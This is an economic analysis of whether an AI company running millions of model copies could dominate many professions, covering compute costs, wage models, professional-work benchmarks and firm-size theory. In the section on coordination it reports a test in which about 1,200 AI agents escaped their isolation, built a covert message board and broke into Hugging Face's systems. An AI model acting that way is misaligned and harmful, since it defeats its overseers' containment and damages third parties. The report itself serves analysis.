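Having a person check the agent's work reduces the saving. If an accountant spends half an hour reviewing the agent's answer, that adds $25, more than four times the agent's price. When AI work is this cheap, the total cost depends more on how often a person has to check it than on the price of computing.

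Customers pay these prices, but a company that owns the model pays less. Anthropic took in about $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Some of that spending went to research and training, so running the models cost less than 59 cents for each dollar customers paid. At that average rate, the tax job cost Anthropic at most about $3.50.

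Work of a given quality is also getting cheaper quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five to ten times a year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a newer estimate of about 13 times a year since 2023. However, according to Gundlach and colleagues, much of the progress in top scores came from models that cost more to use. Last year's AI accountant may cost a tenth as much this year, while this year's best one costs at least as much as last year's best did. A company trying to take over a profession by doing better work than anyone else would have to pay for the best AI available.

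### Anthropic's bill

Anthropic's plans to go public have made its costs unusually visible. In an amended filing of November 2026, the company reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge linked to a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Computing and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the quarter, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

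Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reports that about $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. At $20,000 of computing per copy, the illustrative figure used earlier, $70 billion would run 3.5 million copies for a year if Anthropic spent none of it on research. That is more than the number of accountants and lawyers in the United States combined, but small compared with the American workforce.

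The supply of computing also limits how many copies a company can run. Anthropic usually books most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. When customers wanted more than it had, the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price. A company with AGI could probably find enough chips in a day to run ten thousand extra AI tax accountants, but it would have to order the chips for ten million more than a year in advance. Chip makers, cloud companies and rivals would then have time to notice.

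### What labour is worth once AI can do it

The economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what happens to wages when computing can do any job but remains scarce. In his model, it takes α units of computing to do what one person does in a given kind of work. If L people and Q units of computing do that work, the amount done is

L + Q/α.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality. The economy needs more and more bottleneck work to keep growing, but it can grow with a fixed amount of supplementary work. As computing becomes more plentiful, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too.

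A person doing such work then saves the economy α units of computing, which can produce something else. If one more unit of computing adds A to the economy's output, competition sets the person's wage at

W = A × α.

Suppose a unit of computing adds $30,000 of value a year and it takes three units to do an engineer's work. The engineer earns $90,000, the value of that computing, even though AI can do everything she does. People with several skills earn the most in the work that would take the most computing to replace. Where people still do supplementary work without AI, their wages stay below the value of the computing needed to replace them, since otherwise automating their work would save money.

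Because copies take computing to run, labour that can be copied is still worth the computing it saves. While computing is scarce, AI first takes over the tasks in each occupation that need the least computing, and people keep the others for longer. Restrepo also finds that an economy that uses its computing well gives science extra priority early on, because discoveries make all later work more productive.

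Restrepo models a whole economy with competitive markets, in which AI can also do physical work. The model has no dominant company and can't be used to predict whether one would emerge. In the model, most of the income goes to the owners of computing power. Today, those owners are more often cloud companies than the companies that train the best models.

### Which industry gets the chips?

A company can't use the same chip to prepare tax returns and draft contracts at the same time, so the real cost of putting a copy into a new industry is what its computing power would have earned elsewhere. Economists call this an opportunity cost, and it can be much higher than the cost of running the copy.

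In an example with invented figures, a company has a million units of computing, each costing $20,000 a year, and four kinds of work it could do.

| Work | One person's yearly work sells for | Units needed to do it | Sales per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | $600,000 | 4 | $150,000 |
| Accounting | $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
| Law | $200,000 | 3 | $67,000 |
| Customer support | $40,000 | 1 | $40,000 |

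Accounting gets computing before law does because each unit brings in more in accounting, even though lawyers earn twice as much as accountants. If research and accounting take 400,000 units each, 200,000 are left for law, enough for about 67,000 AI lawyers. The company does better to leave customer support to others. An AI support worker would cost $20,000 to run and bring in $40,000, but the same computing brings in $67,000 in law, so the company would bring in $27,000 less for each support worker it ran.

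This means a company short of computing would enter industries one after another, not all at once. It would expand beyond the first because adding copies to a profession lowers prices there. Once the price of a lawyer's yearly work had dropped from $200,000 to $120,000, the company would earn just as much per unit of computing from customer support. By then, the incumbents in customer support would have had time to adopt AI themselves.

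The order in which a company enters the four kinds of work matters only while computing is hard to get. If it could buy unlimited units at $20,000, it would enter all four immediately, since each brings in more than that. Computing was clearly scarce in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. But Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and Li and Bye think supply might outrun demand. An AI company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments would then have idle chips that it still had to pay for. Using them in its customers' industries would cost it little, so the company could be more tempted to compete with its customers during a glut than during a shortage.

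A chip shortage could still help one company pull ahead. The company whose copies earn the most per chip can afford to pay the most for chips, including those its competitors own. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, to Anthropic. The deal, which also includes part of a second data centre, is worth up to $15 billion a year, about as much as OpenAI spent on computing in 2025.

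## Whether copies can do expert work in each field

A company with enough chips to run ten million copies of an AI system still needs a capable original. Copying a file is exact, so every copy has all the original's skills and gaps. Whether the copies can do expert work therefore depends on whether the original can acquire an expert's skill, and in how many fields.

### Knowledge that is hard to move

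In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" that a planning board could never get the information it would need to run an economy. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which vehicle is about to make a journey half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, goes out of date quickly, and is often hard to put into words. Hayek concluded that the people who have the knowledge should make the decisions. His argument would also apply to a company that tried to run tax practices and shipyards from one headquarters.

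*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models how AI could change this. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. Each café needs equipment, which anyone can own, and local knowledge, such as what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Everyone decides how much effort to put in before they bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns her café can threaten to carry on alone, so she can expect a larger share of what her effort produces.

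Two numbers determine who should own the cafés:

- λ, the coordination gain, is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters controls both cafés instead of one.
- α, local autonomy, is the share of that effort's value that she could produce without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

The model gives each person the average of what they add across every order in which the three could join the business. In half of those orders, the manager joins before headquarters, so she adds only what she can produce alone. In a sixth, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, she joins last, and ownership makes no difference.

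Let V be the value of a little more effort by a manager who works with headquarters at one café. Leaving out the part that ownership doesn't affect, she gets λV/6 from that effort if headquarters owns both cafés. If she owns her own, she gets V/6 + αV/2. Central ownership gives her more reason to work when the first amount is larger, which means

λ > 1 + 3α.

Suppose the businesses are tax offices, V is $600 and α is 0.2. A manager who owns her office gets $100 + $60 = $160. If headquarters owns both offices, she gets $150 when λ is 1.5 and $200 when λ is 2. Local ownership therefore motivates her more only when λ is below 1.6. Headquarters also works harder when it owns the offices, so central ownership can be better overall even when λ is somewhat below 1.6.

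All this assumes that headquarters can own the local knowledge too. In the case Hayek described, only the local manager can have that knowledge, so headquarters can't use her office without her, the coordination gain disappears, and local ownership always does better. But AI can learn some of this knowledge from sales records, transcripts and sensor data, and headquarters can then own that part along with the ovens. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Walmart, whose head office can now learn more about what customers will buy from its tills than a local shopkeeper knows.

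Headquarters also has to process what it learns. If there are N similar offices and headquarters can handle only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 offices and α at 0.2, a headquarters needs a coordination gain above 12 if it can handle ten offices, but only 1.2 if it can handle all 100. An AI that can read every office's files each night would make central ownership much easier to justify.

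Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms and more concentrated industries, and they see signs of both already. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today.

These examples are retailers that grew within retailing, and the model gives less support to a company that enters every industry. A tax office has a lot to coordinate with another tax office but very little with a shipyard, so λ for a tax office and a shipyard is probably close to 1, and even a small amount of local autonomy would favour separate owners. Knowledge can also move from headquarters to local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that if local managers can get a copy of what headquarters knows, they may be able to manage without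 headquarters. A two-person tax practice that downloads an open-weight model is in roughly that position.

### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that would keep decisions spread out. One is the "long tail" of rare cases. An AI that learns from past records may have thousands of ordinary tax returns to learn from, but perhaps only two that involve an inherited foreign vineyard. People often learn more from one or two examples than AI does. They also still read faces and voices better, which helps when a client is hiding something. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these advantages to shrink as AI improves.

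Distance would matter even if AI made every decision. A signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover has to steer itself. Signal delay is a problem for few industries on Earth, though it does affect financial trading and drone warfare. Laws and licences may also require a human to decide, and people may want a human judge or therapist.

None of these forces protects a whole profession, but together they can limit a company's copies to doing most of a job rather than all of it. How much that matters depends on how easily the company can hire someone to do the rest.

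### Skill that passes between machines but not to people

AI systems have skills that are stored in their parameters but that nobody can state as rules. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs call this machine-tacit knowledge. (Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper came out, though OpenAI didn't support the work.) Copying the parameters to another machine transfers the skill without anyone having to explain it.

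An AI's expertise is harder to pass to people than to copies. If an AI accountant flags a deduction as risky and can't give a reliable reason, the human who signs the return has to trust it or redo the analysis. Chatterji and colleagues therefore think methods for making a model's workings understandable could remain valuable however capable AI becomes. A company staffed entirely by copies would need such explanations less often than one that mixes copies with people, at least until a regulator or a client asked for one.

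Someone still has to get human tacit knowledge into the machine once. Chatterji and colleagues retell a story from 1985, when engineers at Matsushita were trying to build a home bread-making machine, but the dough kept baking unevenly. X-rays of machine-kneaded and hand-kneaded loaves didn't help. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, then spent months learning from the head baker at the Osaka International Hotel and noticed how he stretched and twisted the dough. After another year of trials, the machine could do it too. One person had to learn the technique slowly, but afterwards every machine Matsushita sold could use it.

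Some expertise is useful in only one company. An accountant may know that a certain client books its December sales in January, or that the figures from one subsidiary always need checking. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that people who can supply this knowledge may become more valuable as AI takes over general work. Their employer doesn't fully own the knowledge, since they take it with them when they leave. A newcomer's ten thousand AI accountants would start without it. An incumbent could at least give its AI the company's files, and its staff could fill in what the files leave out.

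### What tests of professional work have found

The most favorable evidence that AI can do expert work in many fields comes from GDPval, a test OpenAI released in September 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and other experts compared an AI's work with a person's without being told which was which. By April 2026, experts rated GPT-5.5's work as good as the professional's or better in 84.9% of comparisons, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%.

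A newer version, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, compares models only with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rating of 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856. On this scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the three companies' models are practically level in whatever skill the test measures. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

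GDPval is also getting old. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that it is a poor guide to what today's models can do because OpenAI designed it before agents were very useful. And winning a comparison doesn't mean a client would have paid for the work.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests that more directly, using freelance projects that people had already completed for money. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on the website Upwork supplied the projects, and 240 projects passed the quality checks. They include work in architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and was worth $633, though half took under 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable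 client would accept it.

When the test launched in October 2025, the best AI succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a 15.8% success rate for Claude Fable 5 by the middle of 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November. At that pace, the test may not stay hard for long.

The success rate also affects what an AI worker costs. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. Most attempts failed, so if every attempt had used the full budget, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's fee. At a 41.3% success rate, it would have cost about $360.

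Stricter tests give lower scores. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) includes 50 tax assignments written by tax experts, with up to 123 files each. In one, the client believes it operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews' jobs shows work in five states. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the marking criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, with 10.8%. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6%, although the same model reached the right final result on 81.8% of the returns in TaxLab, the test described earlier. Filling in a return seems to be a much easier job than spotting the problem a client hasn't mentioned. (Surge AI sells training data to AI companies, so it gains when people believe that models still have a lot to learn.)

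The coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, a software benchmark, in October 2026. Artificial Analysis describes it as 132 tasks in real open-source projects, graded on whether the person in charge of the project would accept the AI's change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in November.

| Test | What counts as success | Best score |
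|---|---|---|
| GDPval, April 2026 | Experts rate the AI's work at least as good as a professional's | 84.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0, November 2026 | The project's maintainer would accept the change | 49.1% |
| Remote Labor Index, November 2026 | A reasonable client would accept the work | 41.3% |
| DAYJOB tax assignments, October 2026 | The work meets at least 95% of expert criteria | 10.8% |

Much of the spread in results comes from how each test defines success. A professional whose work is judged worse than GPT-5.5's might also miss a few of Surge AI's criteria. On a test of professional documents, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts, but a human expert in a hurry might not always do so either. Few of the strict tests include a human score. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, deliberately omits one because the result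 would depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work. That is reasonable for a test of quality, but without a human score, a 10.8% pass rate can't show how far the AI is behind an ordinary tax adviser.

### How fields differ

*GDPx* gives the widest comparison between fields. SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialist companies to build its 206 tasks, which cover 11 fields and are designed to be difficult for the best models. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the leaderboard with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%.

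Almost every model scored zero in finance and law. But Kan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks they chose, so these scores are weak evidence that AI is worse at law than at chip design. The differences between models are more informative, since all the models faced the same tasks. Opus 5.5 was best at chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading. Gemini 4 Carbon was best at biology and software engineering, and GPT-6 Astra was best at materials science and AI research. A company that wanted the best worker in every field would have to use models from several AI companies.

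Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have safety filters that sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, which lowers their scores. Kan and colleagues think Muse Wonder Full is the best cybersecurity model available to customers because the filters limit the other two. An AI company could switch the filters off for its own staff, so its models might be better in those fields than its customers can see.

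The Remote Labor Index shows that AI ability varies within professions too. Models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. They can also produce work that looks better than it is. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and untextured.

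These gaps make it harder to enter many industries in the same month. A company could be ready to sell software many months before it can sell tax advice. The tests also leave out much of what professionals do. Scale AI excluded freelance projects that involved physical work, talking to the client or waiting a long time to see whether the result was good. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would correlate with real usefulness but wouldn't show that AI could do a whole profession, because the benchmarks' tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

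### Twenty steps in a row

An expert's job often has many steps that depend on one another. If an accountant misreads a date in step 3, everything she calculates from it will be wrong. If a job has 20 steps and the chance of getting each one right is p, independent of the others, the chance of getting them all right is p²⁰.

In a hypothetical example, a model that gets 96% of steps right would complete a 20-step job correctly 44% of the time. If it got 98% of steps right, that would rise to 67%.

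An average can also hide weak steps, which the model gets right on one try and wrong on the next, or wrong as soon as a detail changes. Suppose the model is completely dependable on only 86% of steps. A 20-step job would then contain, on average, about three steps that it sometimes gets wrong, and only 5% of such jobs would contain none. A company that files the same type of return for thousands of clients should worry about this more than about the average, because small variations between clients will repeatedly expose the weak steps.

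To complete a 20-step task without a mistake nine times out of ten, a model needs to get each step right 99.5% of the time. People aren't that reliable either, which is why accountancy firms have a second person review a return. The next table shows the effect of checking every step, assuming the check never raises a false alarm and someone correctly fixes each mistake it catches.

| Right on each step | No check | Check catches half of mistakes | Check catches 90% |
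|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 96% | 44% | 67% | 92% |
| 98% | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

The arithmetic is probably too pessimistic for real work. If every extra hour added the same risk, AI would fail more often on long projects than on short ones, but on the Remote Labor Index its success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects take humans longer. Some steps are much riskier than others, and an agent can notice a mistake and go back.

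### When checking works

Copies can fix most of their mistakes by checking their work when a right answer is much easier to recognise than to find. A copy can run a program's tests, or check that the two sides of a balance sheet match, thousands of times at almost no cost. The checks also have to come early, because a mistake made at step 3 and found at step 20 may mean redoing 17 steps.

Copying is a disadvantage when one copy checks another's work, because both may make the same mistake. One of Surge AI's clients, Anna, moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date qualifies her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. But a good adviser would warn her that she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027, because she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years. OpenAI's Astra did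 not identify this deadline in any of its five attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 identified it in all five.

If Astra had an even chance of finding the deadline each time, it would miss it five times in a row only 3% of the time. So all its copies seem to share the same gap. Having ten thousand more copies review the advice probably wouldn't help Anna, but having one copy of a different company's model review it would. A company that refused to use its rivals' AI would lose one of the best ways to catch its own mistakes.

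Checking work that has no simple test takes nearly as much skill as doing it. The Center for AI Safety improved its AI workers' results by adding an AI critic, which opened each piece of work, compared it with the client's instructions and sent it back for changes. But when the researchers built an AI judge to replace the human graders, it scored new models' work far too high.

| Model | Projects that human graders accepted | Projects that the AI judge accepted |
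|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

At most about a third of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted could have met the human graders' standard. A company that sent out everything the judge approved would have delivered more bad work than good. Researchers had tuned the judge to match the human graders on older models, where it succeeded, and it still ranked models in nearly the right order. It failed partly because judging this work requires opening and inspecting a 3D file, which is also difficult for AI workers. Better models should be better judges, but flaws in the work they have to judge will also be harder to find.

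### The people who teach the machines

For now, AI companies need human experts to write practice problems and decide how to grade the answers. Reinforcement learning requires problems with answers that a computer can score. A program can often check an answer in mathematics, but in tax law someone has to invent the client, write the records, decide what a good adviser would notice and turn that into grading criteria.

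Companies now supply expert-made tasks for training and testing AI models. Surge AI uses tax specialists such as a lawyer with more than ten years at PwC, Deloitte and Exxon, and every DAYJOB assignment goes through three layers of expert review. The 14 companies behind GDPx supplied 206 tasks, an average of about 15 each. Kan and colleagues attribute much of the past year's improvement in tests for particular fields to the rise of start-ups that build practice environments for AI. They also say the work still needs experts because, once a model is good, only a specialist can write a finance task that it usually fails for a fair reason.

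A company could probably afford this easily for each field. Suppose that learning a profession takes 1,000 experts, each working 200 hours at $150 an hour. That costs $30 million. Spread over ten thousand AI accountants, it adds $3,000 to the cost of each, compared with the $80,000 a year that each saved in the earlier example. Twenty professions would cost $600 million, still less than the $1 billion that the example assumed for training the system. Paying the experts would be worthwhile even if the company had to do it again every year because tax law had changed.

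But paying experts $150 an hour to train an AI can't supply all the knowledge it needs. An outside expert can teach it how to review a company's accounts, but not what one client's finance director tends to leave out. The AI has to learn that by working for the client, and do the same for each new one. Rare cases also keep appearing after the training ends. In some fields, nobody can tell for years whether an answer was right. For example, a plan for passing on a family business may look excellent until the founder dies and the heirs go to court. AI can learn from such results only as fast as they happen, unless older records contain enough similar cases.

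The lasting limit on copying expertise is therefore how much of it experts can express as tasks with marking schemes. General professional skill seems possible to express this way, and the sceptics' claim that expertise can't be copied is getting weaker every month for that kind of skill. Knowledge of particular clients is hard to express this way, and incumbents have most of it.

The teaching also spreads to rivals. An expert who writes tax problems for one AI company can write them for another, and a firm like Surge AI has good reason to sell to several. Surge AI has put the DAYJOB tax assignments on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data. A company that pays to teach its AI a profession will therefore have trouble keeping that teaching from rivals, unless the AI learns from work that only its own copies have done.

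## Whether a company of copies can grow without limit

A company that has taught its AI tax law and can pay for ten million copies still has to get them to work together. Two accountants who share an office can settle a question by talking, but ten thousand need managers, meetings and written procedures, which take time away from clients. If copies have the same trouble, a company of them should stop gaining from growth at some point, as human companies do. Otherwise, it might keep growing until it runs out of customers.

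### Why one firm doesn't make everything

In 1937, Ronald Coase argued that a firm grows as long as managing work internally costs less than buying it from outside. Managing gets harder as the firm grows, and the firm stops growing when buying becomes cheaper. Later economists attributed this difficulty mainly to limited attention, information lost between people, and diverging interests.

Twenty workers form 190 pairs who might need to talk, while 10,000 form about 50 million. Nobody can follow that many conversations, so companies use layers of managers. If each manager can supervise ten people, 10,000 workers need 1,111 managers in four layers. An instruction from the top then passes through four handovers. If each handover preserves 90% of what matters, about two-thirds reaches the workers. Some of the people passing it on also put their own interests, such as a promotion or a lighter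 workload, ahead of what the owners want.

Copies of one AI system should lose much less information in handovers than human workers do. An accountant who takes over a colleague's client gets a folder and a short chat. Imas and colleagues point out that AI copies share the same parameters and can pass on their complete working state, including every document and half-finished calculation.

Each copy can still take in only a limited amount of information. If each of 10,000 copies wrote a 500-token report every day and every copy read them all, each would have to read 5 million tokens a day. According to the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can hold 1 million tokens at a time and then has to condense what it has read. A company of copies would therefore still need a way to decide which copies read which reports.

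Whether copies would share the company's interests is harder to judge. Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, whereas developers can try to design AI agents that don't shirk. But they stress that nobody can yet be sure what goals a trained system has. Copies might agree with one another and still not do what the company wants. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated well, but not on the task OpenAI had set them. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a shared store of software and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Some even made sacrifices for the group, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*.

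AI can also make it cheaper to buy from other companies, which would favour smaller firms. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to research suppliers and compare prices on their own, which would make it easier for a small tax practice to buy whatever it lacks. Imas and colleagues cite research finding that start-ups built around AI have so far employed 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time.

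### Competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence*, the economic model by Imas and colleagues, separates competence from coordination. Competence is skill at the work itself, such as writing code or drafting a report. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how output per worker changes as a firm grows. Nearly all the tests of professional work described earlier measure competence.

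In the model's main example, a firm has m workers, with competence L and average coordination c. Output per worker is

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1).

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work. It rises quickly while the firm is small and then levels off, because there are only so many useful ways to split a job. The last term combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the loss from spreading attention across more colleagues. If c is below 1, the loss outweighs the benefit, and this term shrinks as the firm grows.

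Output per worker is therefore highest at some middle size, which works out as

best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1.

L doesn't appear in this formula, so a more competent AI doesn't change the best size, though it makes a firm of any size more productive. When c is 0.75, as it is for most of the people in the example, the best size is 6 workers. At 0.96 it is about 43, and at 0.99 it is 174.

These sizes are far smaller than a company of ten thousand copies, but a firm can grow past them with some loss of output per worker. The next table uses the same formula to calculate that loss for a firm far above its best size.

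| Coordination (c) | Best size | Output per worker with 10,000 workers, compared with the best | With 10 million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 21% | 4% |
| 0.96 | 43 | 84% | 64% |
| 0.99 | 174 | 97% | 91% |

When c is 0.99, a firm of 10,000 is more than fifty times its best size, yet each worker produces only 3% less. A company could easily put up with that if it had better AI than its rivals or more loyal clients. So copies wouldn't have to coordinate perfectly for a huge company to be workable, though its size would still be a slight handicap. (The number 1.75 is illustrative, and so are the exact sizes.)

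### What changes at one

If c is above 1, the last term grows with the firm, and there is no best size. Every extra worker makes the others more productive on average, so the biggest firm always has the lowest costs. Imas and colleagues call AI that can do this "supercooperative". In a large enough market, nearly all production ends up in one firm staffed entirely by AI.

The change at c = 1 is abrupt only because the market in the model can be arbitrarily large. In practice, an AI with c = 1.01 would behave much like one with c = 0.99. Each time a large firm grows tenfold, its output per worker rises by a factor of 10^(c − 1), which is an increase of 2% if c is 1.01, 12% if it is 1.05 and 26% if it is 1.1. A 2% advantage would be enough to win the whole market in the model, where customers care only about price, but an accountancy firm with a good reputation could probably survive against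 a competitor with that advantage.

Market size also matters. In the example, one market is so deep that buyers will take any amount at the same price. The other is a niche, where the price falls to zero once firms supply 200 units. A supercooperative AI firm takes over the deep market, because it can grow large enough to benefit from its size only there. In the niche, all-human firms and firms that mix people with AI both survive. Bookkeeping for small businesses is closer to a deep market, and advice on inherited foreign vineyards is a niche.

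Past the threshold, better coordination can even shrink the giant firm's workforce, because each copy produces more and fewer copies can meet customers' limited demand.

### How a mixed team can beat better copies

The people in the example include coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers, who score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, a kind of average that stays low if either score is low. A coder alone has a competence of

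2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8,

and so does a writer. But a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5.

An AI that scored 4 at both would be more than twice as competent as any single person in the example, but a thousand copies would still average 4 and 4, and the mixed human team would beat them. Imas and colleagues call the team's advantage "mosaic intelligence". Most tests compare AI with one professional at a time, so they would not detect this advantage.

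People who are good only at coordinating gain even more from being in a team. The two in the example score just 1 at both coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination. Each would earn 0.70 alone but earns 2.41 in a team, because they make six specialists more productive.

This gives human firms only limited protection. The mixed team loses its lead once the AI scores above 5 at both tasks, well short of the specialists' 9. Cheap copies also push down pay before then. Adding an AI about as good as the average person to the model leaves everyone employed but lowers specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90. The model also includes only one type of AI, whereas a real company could train one version to code and another to write, then put them in the same team. The company would probably still have less variety than a firm of people, since versions of one system tend to share weaknesses, but nobody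 has measured how much less.

### A giant firm is not the same as a rich one

In the model, every firm breaks even, however large it is. If one made a profit, an outsider could offer to replace the entire industry on better terms, and everyone would accept. Imas and colleagues use this assumption to work out which firms survive, and they emphasise that their results aren't forecasts. In practice, they say, regulation, competition among AI providers, limits on capacity and inflexible supply contracts would probably stop a single firm from taking over.

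A real giant might do better than break even. If c were 1.05, a rival a tenth of its size would have unit costs about 12% higher, so the giant could charge nearly 12% more than its own unit costs before that rival could undercut it. To compete on equal terms, an outsider would have to start out as large as the giant. How much profit the giant could make would depend on how far c was above 1 and whether any other company was already about as large.

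The giant firm could also be a bank or an accountancy firm rather than an AI company. Any firm in the model can rent as many copies as it likes at the same price, so the giant firm has no better AI than anyone else. Its only advantage is having more copies working together.

When c is below 1, the model predicts that a large market will contain many small firms, but doesn't specify who owns them. One company could own a thousand teams of seven copies each, all working separately. Human companies struggle to do this because, as Branwen argued, they can't reproduce a good team exactly, but an AI company could. If separate teams gain nothing from having the same owner, though, a thousand teams with different owners would have the same costs. Poor coordination therefore doesn't prevent one company from becoming enormous, but the company would need some other advantage, such as better AI, to take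 business from smaller ones.

### From one market to many

Even a supercooperative AI would give its owner one giant firm in one market. To expand into many industries, the company has to gain from being in several at once. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways this could happen: skills that carry over between fields, and lower costs of keeping many different capabilities in one firm.

Keeping an unused capability is expensive for a human company. An engineering firm that wants to stay ready to design bridges has to pay bridge engineers even in years when nobody orders a bridge. It also has to train new ones, give them interesting work so they don't leave, and find managers who understand what they do. An AI company can stop running its AI bridge engineers and keep the file. It has to pay for updates when design codes change, but it spends almost nothing while the skill sits unused. This is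 an economy of scope, and it grows with the number of fields the company covers.

Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which firms can merge, combining their capabilities, or split up. In the model, as the cost of holding different capabilities falls and different markets begin to value similar capabilities, the economy changes suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. Suppose a tax practice and a law firm would gain $5 million a year by merging, but managing them together would cost an extra $8 million, so they stay separate. If AI cuts that management cost to $4 million, the merger pays. The change can be sudden because the same AI reaches other industries at about the same time, so hundreds of mergers that didn't pay last year could start to pay this year.

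This is the best theoretical support for the idea that one company could disrupt many industries at once, but it has two large qualifications. The model produces a few large firms rather than one, and the $5 million has to come from something the two firms can't get without merging. If both can rent the same general AI, they already share its skill in tax and law, so a merger adds little. The argument works best for an AI company that keeps its best system to itself, or one whose copies get better at legal work by learning things from tax work that no rival can learn. Even then, the company would have to pay to maintain licences and insurance in each field.

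Hadfield and Koh also expect AI to create new industries by speeding up research. A company would face fewer obstacles in a new industry than in tax or law, because no incumbents would have loyal clients there. For the same reason, the company's rivals could enter just as easily.

They add that large firms don't necessarily have market power, and that market power doesn't necessarily harm consumers.

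### When agents first worked in teams

In 2025, adding agents to a job often made the results worse. According to Imas and colleagues, Cemri and colleagues found that teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, because the agents worked at cross purposes, lost information in handovers or didn't check results properly.

Kim and colleagues at Google ran 180 controlled experiments with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find out when teams of AI agents do better than a single agent (Fortune, 2025). Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports that the largest gain from using a team was 81%, on financial analysis, where one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. The largest loss was 70%, on a planning test in which each step changed the situation for the next. According to The Decoder, once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time, adding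 more agents brought little benefit or did harm.

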